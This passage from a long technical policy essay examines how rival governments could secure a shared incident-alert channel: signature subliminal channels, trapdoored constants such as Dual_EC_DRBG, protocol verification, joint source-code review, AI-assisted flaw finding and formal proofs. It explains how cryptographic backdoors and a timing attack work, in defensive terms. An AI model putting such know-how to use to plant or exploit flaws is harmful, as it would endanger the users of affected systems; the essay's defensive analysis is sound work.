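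The signer can still pretend to crash whenever the result doesn't suit its attack. If it could do this without limit, it could in effect keep redrawing its number. Wally's *Anti-Exfil Protocol*, the documentation of a software library for such devices, estimated in 2020 that an attack would need more than 100 aborted signatures. It advises showing the user a frightening warning whenever a device cannot be made to sign. The warning should imply that anyone who sees it more than a few times, say 20 in all, ought to change manufacturer. The count has to continue when the user replaces the device, because the leaked pieces remain useful for as long as the key stays the same. A government could adopt a stricter rule and replace both the terminal and the key after the second unexplained failure.

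*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) proposed a more general remedy. A reverse firewall is a machine between the user's computer and the outside world that alters the messages passing through it. It must not disrupt the protocol when the computer works correctly, and it must keep the protocol secure and let no information out when someone has tampered with the computer. It does this by re-randomising messages, replacing the sender's random choices with new ones while keeping each message valid. The firewall holds none of the user's secrets. A government can also connect several in a row, from different suppliers, and needs only one of them to be uncompromised.

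Ateniese and colleagues proved that, for signatures, the firewall must shut itself down permanently when it receives an invalid signature. If it only blocked the bad message, a corrupt signer could leak the key through the pattern of blocked and delivered messages. On an alert channel, the shutdown would let anyone who controls the signer silence the terminal with one bad signature. The firewall also can't do much for ML-DSA, because it would have to make new valid signatures without the secret key, and ML-DSA is meant to prevent that even for a message that already has a signature.

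Encryption can leak in the same way, because many methods start each message with a random value. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz credit Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway with a simple fix, which is to number the messages in sequence and use the number instead of the random value. An alert needs a serial number anyway to prevent replays, and the recipient can check that the number is the next in the sequence.

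### Constants and algorithms with a trapdoor

Subliminal channels require malicious code in the program. A trapdoor in a constant or an algorithm is worse in one respect, because it works even when the program has no malicious code and follows the specification. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA promoted and NIST, the American standards agency, approved in 2006.

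The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point, but on a suitable curve nobody has a practical way to recover the number *s* from *Q* and *sQ*. The generator holds a secret *s*, outputs most of the digits of *sQ*, and uses *sP* to make its next secret. This is safe if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. Suppose the designer chose *P* to be 3*Q*, and *s* is 5. The designer multiplies the output, 5*Q*, by 3 to get 15*Q*, which equals 5*P*, and can then compute the generator's next secret. From then on the designer can predict all of its output, including any keys made from it. The real multiplier would be a huge number, and the generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so the designer would also have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

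*Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) describes how the suspicion grew. A Canadian company, Certicom, filed a patent application on the possible backdoor in 2005 but did not publicise it. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed it out publicly in 2007. They proved that whoever chose the points could have a backdoor, but nobody outside the NSA has shown the multiplier itself. The standard stayed in force until September 2013, when newspapers reported from Edward Snowden's documents that the NSA had been weakening encryption standards. NIST then advised against the generator and withdrew it seven months later. In 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote that the agency's continued support for the generator after the warning was "regrettable", but he did not say that the agency had planted a backdoor.

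An outsider can take over such a backdoor. The American company Juniper used the generator in its network equipment with a *Q* of its own. In 2012 someone broke into Juniper's code and replaced that *Q* with another. Researchers established this after Juniper disclosed the intrusion in 2015. Changing that one constant was probably enough to let whoever picked the new *Q* decrypt customers' traffic.

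The same kind of mistake can happen without a spy. In March 2019, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague examined Swiss Post's internet voting system, which the Spanish company Scytl had built. The system's servers shuffled the encrypted votes and had to prove that they had not altered any. The proof relied on commitments. A server uses a commitment to fix a value without revealing it, and must not be able to change that value later.

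Suppose a commitment to the value 5 is 2^5 × 8^1, which is 256, where the exponent 1 is a random number that hides the 5. A cheat can later claim to have committed to 2, because 2^2 × 8^2 is also 256. This works because 8 is 2^3. Real systems use enormous numbers and calculate with remainders, so nobody can find such a relationship between the two bases (here 2 and 8) unless they chose the bases to have it. Scytl's software generated the bases at random but provided no evidence that the relationship between them was unknown. A corrupt server operator could therefore have kept the relationship, changed votes and produced a proof that passed every check.

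The researchers found no sign that the error was deliberate and thought it consistent with an honest mistake. Swiss Post confirmed the error and said that Scytl had failed to correct it fully after its discovery in 2017. It also said that an attacker would have needed control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. This defence would do little to reassure rival governments, because the insider each one fears is the operator of the other terminal.

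To prevent such trapdoors, designers can derive constants by hashing a published phrase, so that nobody can pick numbers with a secret relationship. Some freedom remains, because a designer who tries a million phrases can expect to find a weakness that affects one constant in a million. To remove most of this freedom, each government can choose a random value and send the other its hash before revealing it, as with the keys. They then derive the constants from both values. If one side refuses to reveal its value, they should record the refusal and start again, as with the aborted signatures.

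A whole algorithm is harder to judge. In 2013 the NSA published two compact ciphers, Simon and Speck, and later proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Delegates from several countries, including American allies, objected because they had Dual_EC_DRBG in mind and felt that the NSA had not properly explained how it chose the designs. The agency replied that it believed the ciphers were secure, published more notes on the design and dropped the weakest versions from its proposal. In 2018 ISO rejected the ciphers for its general standard on lightweight encryption, but later that year it included them in standards for radio tags. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full ciphers. The delegates based their votes on the NSA's record and its reluctance to explain, which seems reasonable when other good ciphers are available.

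Suspicion of the Russian cipher Kuznyechik came from its mathematics. It uses an S-box, a fixed table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. The cipher's designers said they found the table by searching randomly for one with good properties. In 2016 Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko found a hidden structure in the table, and in 2019 Perrin described a simpler and more striking one. There are about 2^1684 possible tables and fewer than 2^83 with this structure, so the chance of drawing one at random is below 2^-1600. The designers told ISO that they had not deliberately put in any structure, which is very hard to believe given those odds. But an undisclosed structure is not necessarily a backdoor, and no one has found an attack that uses this one. The designers may simply have preferred not to explain their method.

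If a designer will not give a full derivation that two governments can both repeat, they can choose another algorithm without deciding which explanation is right. Reviewers can likewise remove an unexplained function without proving bad intent. Asking for a derivation is reasonable, because the S-box in the AES standard comes from a short published formula.

### Checking the design with Tamarin and ProVerif

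A protocol can combine sound algorithms badly. ProVerif and Tamarin are free programs that search for such design faults. An analyst describes the messages as symbols, not bits, and writes rules for what each party does. The tool assumes an attacker who controls the whole network and can read, block, replay and recombine messages, but can decrypt something only with the right key. The analyst then states a property, such as "whenever Beijing accepts an alert, Washington sent that alert, and Beijing has not accepted it before". Tamarin works backwards from a violation of the property to find a sequence of steps that leads to it. ProVerif translates the protocol into logical clauses and tries to show that no such sequence exists.

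For the protocol without serial numbers, either tool should quickly produce the replayed alert as a counterexample. If no violation exists, the tool can prove this for any number of messages and sessions, which testing cannot do. However, the tools do not always finish, and ProVerif sometimes reports an attack that is impossible.

David Basin, Ralf Sasse and Jorge Toro-Pozo of ETH Zurich used Tamarin to examine EMV, the international standard for payment cards, whose documentation runs to more than 2,000 pages. In 2020 they found that, in contactless payments, Visa cards send the terminal a field that determines whether the customer must enter a PIN and is not protected from alteration. They built an app that changed this field in transit to indicate that the customer's phone had already checked their identity. Using the app with their own cards, they made purchases in real shops above the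 limit for payments without a PIN. They proposed a correction and verified it with Tamarin.

An alert format could easily contain the same fault. If the word "exercise" were in a header that the signature didn't cover, an intruder could make a real alert look like a drill without invalidating the signature.

These tools suit rivals. The model of a small protocol is usually a few hundred lines long, and each government can run it on its own computer with its own copy of the tool. They still have to agree that the model matches the written specification. The tools also assume the algorithms are perfect, so they will not find a generator like Dual_EC_DRBG, a signature with a chosen last byte or a commitment with a trapdoor. The governments need cryptographers to find those. Proofs about code come later and use different tools.

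### American and Chinese algorithms in 2026

The United States has mostly chosen its algorithms. The NSA requires secret government systems to use AES with 256-bit keys for encryption, SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashes, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. NIST standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA in August 2024 to replace methods such as RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. The NSA wants new equipment for these systems to support the full set from January 2027. Kostyuk and Landau found in 2022 that NIST was still the only credible source of internationally trusted standards, despite Dual_EC_DRBG.

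China has its own algorithms, with SM4 for encryption, SM3 for hashes and SM2 for signatures and key agreement. ISO has included all three in its standards, so both governments can refer to a text that neither controls. SM2 uses elliptic curves, so the same quantum computer would break it. In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited proposals from around the world for a new generation of algorithms. NIST took almost eight years to go from a similar invitation to finished standards, so an incident channel may have to start before the Chinese process ends. Several winners of an earlier Chinese competition rely on lattice problems, as ML-DSA does. If the new Chinese standard does too, combining it with ML-DSA would protect against a trapdoor in one of them but much less against a discovery that weakens lattice methods in general.

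Choosing a cipher for secrecy is fairly easy, because the sender can encrypt with both AES and SM4 under separate keys, which is safe if either cipher is secure. SM4 has only 128-bit keys, so it has less margin against quantum computers than AES-256, but this matters little if AES is secure. If officials exchange the keys in person, as the CATALINK designers proposed, the channel needs no key-agreement method, which removes most of the concern about quantum computers.

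Choosing a signature algorithm involves a trade-off between preventing hidden data and resisting quantum computers. RSA signatures can be made unique, but they aren't safe from quantum computers. ML-DSA is meant to be safe from them, but the NSA requires its largest version, which by Idrassi's count can hide 4,448 bytes in each signature, more than eight times the 512 bytes of text in an alert. SM2 also draws a random number for every signature, so it has the problem of the redrawn byte.

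Governments that already exchange secret keys in person can instead replace the signature with an authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a shared key. The recipient computes the same tag and compares the two. Only one value is correct, so the sender can't hide information in the tag. Each alert could carry one tag based on SHA-384 and another on SM3. The Pentagon has long relied on related codes for nuclear orders. But the recipient also has the key and could have written the alert itself, so a tag can't prove to an arbitrator which government wrote it.

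This hardly matters for the alert itself, since Beijing knows whether it forged its own incoming message. If the governments want evidence for later disputes, each can sign a daily record of the traffic with ML-DSA on a separate machine that holds no other secrets. The signatures could still carry thousands of hidden bytes, but the machine could leak only its own key and a log the other side already has.

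## Reviewing source code with a rival

Someone other than the programmer should review the code that implements the agreed protocol. Each government can review its own terminal software in private, so they need a joint review only for code that both sides run, such as a shared program or a small library that computes the authentication tags in both terminals. A government might also ask to see the other's separate program, perhaps because it fears that badly written software will lose the terminal's keys.

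### From handing over the code to closing a finding

The side that wrote the software hands over everything that goes into the program, including borrowed libraries, build instructions and tests. Both sides record a hash of the whole package, so that each finding refers to a specific line and version. The reviewers should choose what to read and in what order. The author's side also needs a deadline for supplying anything missing, because delay is the easiest way to obstruct a review without refusing it.

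If the reviewers can't have their own copy of the code, they need to read it in a closed room, and both sides will care where that room is. On the author's premises, the author's side can watch which files the reviewers focus on and learn what the reviewers' intelligence service knows how to look for. On the reviewers' premises, the author's side can't tell whether somebody has copied the code. A room in a third country, with guards from both governments, reduces both problems but costs more.

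Reviewers also need a computer to search the code, run programs that look for common mistakes, compile the source and test the compiled program with malformed messages. A computer the reviewers bring could copy the source, while one the host supplies could display different files from the ones it compiles. One solution is to buy several identical computers in ordinary shops. The reviewers pick one at random, which stays in the review room, and both sides take others apart to inspect them.

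*Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* (Chaki 2016) describes a way to check code without letting the other side read it. Chaki, Christian Schallhart and Helmut Veith designed it for car makers whose suppliers won't show their source code. The customer places a sealed computer at the supplier's site. The computer receives the source, runs the agreed checks, compiles the program, and signs the verdict and the binary with the customer's key. Everything it sends passes through a filter that the supplier controls. The random numbers in its signatures could still carry hidden messages (a subliminal channel), so the designers fix those numbers in encrypted form beforehand and let the supplier unlock and check each one. They proved that the binary and the verdict come from the same source, and that the customer learns nothing about the source beyond what those two reveal. The proof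 depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and assumes that nobody opens the machine. Rival governments would have to trust the seal, and the machine can run only fully automated checks.

Closed reviews usually forbid visitors to take away code, and the host may inspect their notes. These measures protect trade secrets quite well, but they offer little protection against a hostile reviewer, because a flaw can be as small as *n* ≤ 512 in place of *n* < 512, which is easy to remember without notes.

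Reviewers should put their questions in writing, and the author's engineers should answer by pointing to the specification, the code or a test that both sides can run. If the engineers can justify a piece of code only by explaining it aloud, they should rewrite the code.

The record of a finding gives the version, the line, the requirement that the code breaks and, where possible, an input that makes the code fail. The side that wrote the code corrects or removes it by an agreed date. The reviewers then check the new version and look for the same mistake elsewhere before both sides sign the record as closed.

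### Public code or a reading room

Publishing the code makes most of these rules unnecessary. Each government can read it at home, for as long as it likes, with tools it would rather not reveal. Researchers in other countries can read it too. An incident channel's security depends on keeping its keys secret, so publishing the code does little to weaken it. The CATALINK prototype is already public.

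But publication also helps criminals and other governments look for flaws, and it does not guarantee that anyone friendly will look. The Heartbleed error in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library used by a large share of websites, let strangers read a server's memory. It was in the public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. If either government objects to publication, the two can exchange complete copies in confidence, which still lets each side examine the code with its own tools.

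Companies have mostly preferred to control access to their source code, because the code is their product. Microsoft (2003) announced a Government Security Program that gave governments limited access to Windows source code. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003) reported that NATO and a Russian agency were among the first to join, and that many observers saw the program as an attempt to slow the spread of open-source software. Members could read code online and visit Microsoft's headquarters for one or two weeks. China joined the same year.

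The program still runs, and Microsoft's *Government Security Program* lists more than 100 agencies, from over 40 countries and international organisations, and four centres that officials can visit. According to Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code*, officials can browse and search the code online but not change it, and they usually have to review it online before visiting a centre. They may look for vulnerabilities. Microsoft gives no figures for what the agencies have found, so the program is better evidence that rival governments will accept such terms than that the reviews work.

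The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky offered its source code to the US government after the government banned its products from official networks in 2017. The government declined, according to Channel Futures' *Why Partners Should Care About Russian Mandatory Source Code Reviews*. Kaspersky opened a "transparency center" in Zurich in 2018 and several more later. Customers and officials can examine the source code and updates there, and rebuild the program to compare it with the released version. The US Commerce Department banned sales of the software anyway in June 2024.

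An antivirus program can read every file on a computer and receives new instructions many times a day, so a clean review of last month's version gives little assurance about tomorrow's. The US government was also worried about the Russian government's power over the company, which a code review would not change. An incident terminal that does one small job and rarely changes is far easier to approve.

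### The Russian review of ArcSight

In 2016 the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) let a Russian company, Echelon, examine the source code of ArcSight, a program the Pentagon was using to detect attacks on its networks. Echelon had close ties to the Russian military and was working for FSTEC, the Russian defence agency that had to certify ArcSight before HPE could sell it in Russia. Fortune's *White House Official Warns U.S. Tech Companies Against Doing This* (2017), a Reuters story, reports that, according to HPE, the review took place under close supervision at an HPE research centre outside Russia, and no code left the premises.

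Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, called such reviews "problematic" for security but said he worried more about intellectual property. The Pentagon told Congress in December 2017 that the reviews might help countries discover vulnerabilities. McAfee and Symantec, American security companies that had also allowed Russian reviews, said that year that they would stop. Marcus Harris, a lawyer who had worked for the German software company SAP, told Channel Futures that a substantive review shows the reader vulnerabilities to exploit.

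The digital-rights group EFF replied that reviewing source code is ordinary good practice and that secrecy gives engineers a false sense of safety. It also pointed out that Reuters, in a further report in January 2018, had found no cyberattack in which a source code review played a part. This is a fair point after years of such reviews, but it doesn't prove much, because investigators who trace an attack to a flaw can rarely tell whether the attacker found it by reviewing the source code or by reverse-engineering the binary.

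### Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury

Britain's arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, was far more thorough than any of these. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the equipment that British operators used. Huawei owned it, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, came to direct its work. By 2020 the NCSC had not agreed a similar strategy with any other supplier.

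All staff at the centre needed the same clearance as British intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort while they waited for it, typically for six months, and at least one failed to get clearance and had to leave. The UK government review *Huawei Cyber Security* recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and that an Oversight Board supervise the centre. The board began work in 2014 with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, but GCHQ had the final say. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

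Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the board's published reports. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), British security teams had approved the centre's new building, and Huawei had cleared it to hold all of the company's source code. Huawei had 30 days to deliver source code on request and 12 weeks to deliver hardware, but it did not always meet these deadlines.

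The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. That year it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators, many of them elementary. The software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

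In the same product, reviewers found a function whose name marked it as the safe way to copy memory. A line elsewhere in the code replaced it with the unsafe version, so a reader who trusted the name would have missed the problem. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice to avoid fixing it. The NCSC did not believe the Chinese state was behind the defects.

The British also learned to test Huawei's answers. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing third-party components. The NCSC chose OpenSSL as an example and ran its own queries on the live development database. It found that Huawei's rules permitted an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws.

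The most serious failure was that, after eight years, nobody could show that the binaries running in British networks came from the source code that the reviewers had read. Of the four products Huawei had supplied for a trial, one had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version, and the centre had not finished validating the others. The computers that built the software contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools could produce different binaries from the same source. The board could therefore offer only "limited assurance". Before their reviewers start reading, rival governments should have a build process that always produces the same binary from the same source. Otherwise, the reviewers may spend years studying code that doesn't match the software in use.

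In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei called the report's findings vital input and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020 and linked eight product builds to their source code. But correcting individual flaws had not changed the way Huawei wrote code, and the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of the software that year.

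American sanctions then hindered the inspections. Washington put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, and because HCSEC was part of Huawei's British company, the sanctions covered the inspectors too. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company to keep it working. The sanctions also forced Huawei to make chips with unfamiliar tools, which made the equipment harder for the British to assess. If Washington and Beijing review code together, they should exempt the reviewers, their tools and the test equipment from export controls in advance.

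In October 2022 Britain ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Under the UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, operators may use the remaining equipment and install ordinary updates only after HCSEC or an approved replacement has evaluated the risk. The public can no longer see how well this works. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* noted that no annual report had appeared since 2021, although work in Banbury continued. The government has since closed the oversight committee and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

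Britain now seems to prefer excluding suppliers to inspecting their products. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would give ministers new powers to restrict risky suppliers. A government can exclude a telephone equipment supplier when other companies sell the equipment, but it can't replace the other government on an incident channel.

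### When the reviewer keeps the flaw

A reviewer who finds a flaw can report it or keep it secret to exploit later. GCHQ, which directed the work in Banbury, also spies on foreign networks, and Huawei sells similar equipment around the world. No public evidence shows that GCHQ held back a finding, but Huawei had no way to check.

The United States and China both have procedures that allow them to keep software flaws secret. American agencies weigh the benefits of disclosing a flaw against its intelligence value. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, possibly before a fix exists.

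A reviewer who finds a flaw has more reason to keep it secret if only the rival runs the code. ArcSight was a tempting target because the Pentagon relied on it and the Russian military did not. If both governments run the same program, the flaw exposes the reviewer's own terminal too. The reviewer could secretly fix its own copy, but the hash of the fixed binary would no longer match the agreed one. If a government would gain about as much by exploiting the flaw as it would lose if its rival exploited it, keeping quiet is a good bet only if the rival is less likely than not to find it. The temptation to keep quiet grows if the program borrows a library that banks and ministries also use, so shared code should not be used for anything else.

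When each government uses its own implementation, a reviewer can keep flaws in the other side's program secret without risk to its own side. This is another reason for each government to keep such code private, or to publish it so that friendly researchers can find the same flaws.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief recommends open-source code for the core of commercial products, on the grounds that many contributors and inspectors leave fewer flaws for a foreign government to find. But inspection can be slow, as with Heartbleed, a flaw that was in the open-source library OpenSSL for about two years before it was disclosed. Publishing code makes it harder for a reviewing government to count on a flaw staying secret, but that government may still have years to use it.

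The governments could also exchange hashes of their lists of findings before exchanging the lists themselves, as with the keys. Neither side could then wait for the other's list and admit only to what is already on it.

The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams have missed. Suppose Washington reports 20 flaws, Beijing reports 15, and 12 are on both lists. Beijing has found 12 of Washington's 20, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all flaws, its 15 imply a total of 25. The two lists contain 23 different flaws, so about two remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. A well-hidden backdoor is harder to find, so the true number is probably higher.

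Sealing the lists makes it riskier to withhold flaws but does not prevent it. Beijing does not know which of its 15 flaws Washington has also found. If it withholds one at random, there is an 80% chance that Washington reports it anyway. But if Beijing correctly guesses the three that Washington has missed and withholds them, the lists will share 12 flaws and Washington's will have another eight. The estimated total will then be 20, the same as the number reported, so it will appear that no flaws remain even though Beijing has kept three.

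The author's side can test whether reviewers are withholding serious flaws by depositing a sealed list of flaws and then planting them in the code. Suppose the reviewers normally find 80% of planted flaws, whether serious or trivial. If they report most of the trivial ones but none of five serious ones, the chance that honest reviewers would miss all five is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. The reviewers can still claim bad luck, and the author's side must then remove every planted flaw, including any the reviewers did not mention. It should run the test on a copy that nobody will install.

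A duty to fix addresses the risk that the author's side will leave a reported flaw in place, but it does nothing about flaws that nobody reports. The author's side can remove some of those, even without knowing about them, by rewriting the riskiest parts of the code. After HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment in 2019, Huawei rewrote some of the code that handled incoming messages, and HCSEC examined the new version. However, a rewrite can introduce new flaws, and the reviewers have to start again on that part.

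### How well people find planted flaws

Entrants to the Underhanded C Contest wrote programs in C that looked harmless but misbehaved. In 2015 its organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, on a task involving an imagined disarmament treaty between two states that distrust each other. Under the treaty, an inspection program would compare the radiation from a supposed warhead with a reference measurement and report whether they matched. Contestants had to write a version that worked normally but would report a match for a fake warhead when the cheating state wanted one.

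The contest received more than 40 entries. In the winning program, by the Swedish programmer Linus Åkesson, two files used the same name for a number format, but it meant a 64-bit number in one and a 32-bit number in the other. Each file looked correct when read alone, and the error could pass for an accident. The contest showed that a programmer can hide a deniable cheat in a program of modest length written for almost exactly this kind of treaty. It didn't measure how often reviewers would catch such a cheat, because the judges knew that every entry contained one.

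To measure how well reviewers find ordinary flaws, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers in 2013 to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The average developer found about a third of them, nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers did not necessarily do better. If each reviewer independently had a one-in-three chance of finding any given flaw, eight reviewers together would have a 96% chance of finding that flaw and about a 76% chance of finding all seven. Real teams do worse because people tend to miss the same difficult flaws.

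Careful reading is also slow. The formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s covered roughly 100 lines an hour. In 2006 Jason Cohen, of the software company SmartBear, analysed 2,500 reviews at Cisco and recommended reading no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for at most 90 minutes at a time. Even at 400 lines an hour for ten full working days, a visitor to Microsoft would read only 32,000 lines, while Windows XP had roughly 40 million. Cryptographic code should be read more slowly, since a single wrong symbol can break it.

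### What AI review finds

AI has made thorough review much cheaper. The best measurement of how well it finds planted flaws comes from a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concluded in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched 54 million lines of code without human help. Together, the systems found 54 (77%) of the 70 flaws DARPA had planted and corrected 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

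A single run of a model was much less reliable at the time. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's model o3 about 3,300 lines of Linux code containing a flaw he already knew about. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs, reported a flaw that didn't exist in 28, and found nothing in most of the rest. At that rate, 100 runs have a more than 99.9% chance of finding the flaw at least once, but somebody has to sort the true reports from the false ones.

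Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026, after false reports, many of them written with AI, had overwhelmed the project. Two rival governments could also obstruct each other with false reports. They can largely prevent this by accepting a machine-generated finding only if it includes an input that makes the program fail or cites the exact requirement the code breaks.

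AI systems quickly got better at finding vulnerabilities in 2026, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. In January OpenSSL published corrections for 12 vulnerabilities, all of which the company AISLE had found with its AI system. In March Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A month later its Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for careful human review.

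Most of these successes involve accidental errors, many of which crash the program or corrupt its memory, and a machine can confirm this by running the code. A planted flaw may do neither. A terminal that accepts an alert marked "exercise" as real will run normally, and the AI can recognise the fault only if the specification forbids it. Someone planting a backdoor can also test drafts on every available model and submit one that none of them flags. Each government should therefore use some tools that the other has never seen.

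Using AI to review the code is difficult in a closed room. No AI company will want to install its best model in a rival government's building, and sending the code to a model elsewhere would break the room's rules. This is a strong reason to publish the code, or at least to exchange full copies.

A newer worry is that one side's AI may be much better than the other's. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair their software first. Suppose a shared program has 20 flaws, and the American AI finds 90% of them and the Chinese AI 60%. If the two search independently, only Washington will know about roughly seven of the flaws. Sealed lists offer Beijing little protection, because Washington can run public Chinese models, see which flaws they miss, and leave those off its list.

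Beijing might reasonably refuse to run shared code on such terms, and Washington would refuse in its place. The governments can narrow the gap in their ability to find flaws by letting independent researchers in other countries search the code with the best models they can get. They can also shrink the program. A better AI is a large advantage when the program has 20 flaws, but if the program does so little that the weaker side's tools can find nearly all its flaws, the stronger side has few left to keep to itself.

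## Proving that the code does what the protocol says

Reviewers can report the flaws they find, but they cannot show that none remain. A formal proof can rule out whole classes of them.

Such proofs suit rivals because checking one is far easier than finding one. Similarly, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works, no matter who found them. A formal proof is a file in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a proof checker is a program that rejects the file if any step breaks a rule. American engineers could spend years on a proof, and Chinese engineers could check it in an afternoon with a checker they had written themselves. They would not need to trust the Americans' competence or motives, but they would need to read the theorem (the statement that the proof establishes) and decide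 whether it is the property they want proved.

Wick (2020), in *Formal Methods for NC3*, recommends such proofs for nuclear communications systems, including CATALINK. These systems, like an incident channel, are hard to test because they run rarely and matter most in conditions that nobody can predict. Wick separates the proof that the protocol has the desired properties, which tools like Tamarin and ProVerif handle, from the proof that the code implements the protocol.

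### A routine that compares two tags

Suppose the incident terminal uses authentication codes and has to compare the tag it has computed for an alert with the one it received. A tag based on SHA-384 has 48 bytes, and a programmer might write the comparison like this in the language C:

```c
int same(const unsigned char a[48], const unsigned char b[48]) {
    unsigned char d = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 48; i++)
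        d = d | (a[i] ^ b[i]);
    return d == 0;
}
```

The operation `^` compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 0 only if they are identical. The operation `|` collects the differences in `d`, where a bit that has become 1 stays 1. The function returns 1 if `d` is still 0 at the end, and 0 otherwise.

The property to prove is that, for all tags *a* and *b*, the function returns 1 exactly when all 48 bytes match. If the property required only that matching tags give 1, a function that always returned 1 would satisfy it, and the terminal would accept every forgery.

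There are 2^768 possible pairs of tags, so nobody can test them all. The proof instead uses a statement that stays true throughout the loop: after *k* rounds, *d* is 0 exactly when the first *k* bytes match. This is true at the start, when *k* and *d* are both 0 and there is nothing to compare. The next task, which programmers call a proof obligation, is to show that each round keeps it true:

> If *d* = 0 exactly when the first *k* bytes match, then *d* | (*a*[*k*] ^ *b*[*k*]) = 0 exactly when the first *k* + 1 bytes match.

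This follows because `|` gives 0 only when both inputs are 0. If the new *d* is 0, then the old *d* was 0, so the first *k* bytes match, and the result of `^` was 0, so the next byte matches too. After the loop's 48 rounds, *d* is therefore 0 exactly when all 48 bytes match. The checker confirms that each step follows from the definitions of the operations, whatever the bytes are.

Suppose the programmer had written `i < 4`. The function would compare only four bytes, so a forger would need at most 2^32 guesses. The proof would fail at the last step because nothing shows that the other 44 bytes match. The proof would also fail if the function accepted one secret value of *a* regardless of *b*, a backdoor that ordinary tests would almost certainly miss.

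This property is functional correctness, which means that the code gives the right answer. Memory safety is a separate property, which means that the code touches only the memory it is supposed to use. For each `a[i]`, a proof of memory safety must show that *i* is between 0 and 47. If the programmer had written `i <= 48`, the last round would read past the end of the tag, and this proof would fail. Writing the code in the programming language Rust removes part of this work. According to Microsoft, a proof about C code often has to show that two pieces of memory do not overlap, whereas Rust's rules guarantee this for any two that a program can change.

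Neither property covers timing. A programmer might want to save time by stopping at the first difference:

```c
if (a[i] != b[i]) return 0;
```

This version gives the same answers and is equally memory-safe. But it takes slightly longer when more bytes match, so a forger who can measure the delay can find the first byte by trying up to 256 values and keeping the slowest, then do the same for the second. This takes at most 12,288 guesses, compared with up to 2^384 without the delays, although a real attacker would repeat each guess to average out noise in the timing.

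To exclude this leak, the proof has to show that any two runs of the program with the same public inputs but different secrets take the same branches and read the same memory addresses. A simple automatic check for this, described in Karthikeyan Bhargavan's slides for the OpenSSL Conference, forbids branching on a secret, comparing secrets, using a secret as an array index, and any arithmetic, such as division, whose duration depends on a secret. The last line of `same` needs an explicit exception, which is harmless because the terminal's response reveals anyway whether the tags matched. The check works on source code, so it doesn't prevent leaks that the compiler or the processor introduces. It was still useful. While verifying their Rust code, Bhargavan's team found KyberSlash, a division with secret-dependent timing in several implementations of Kyber, the method that became ML-KEM.

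### What the large proofs cost

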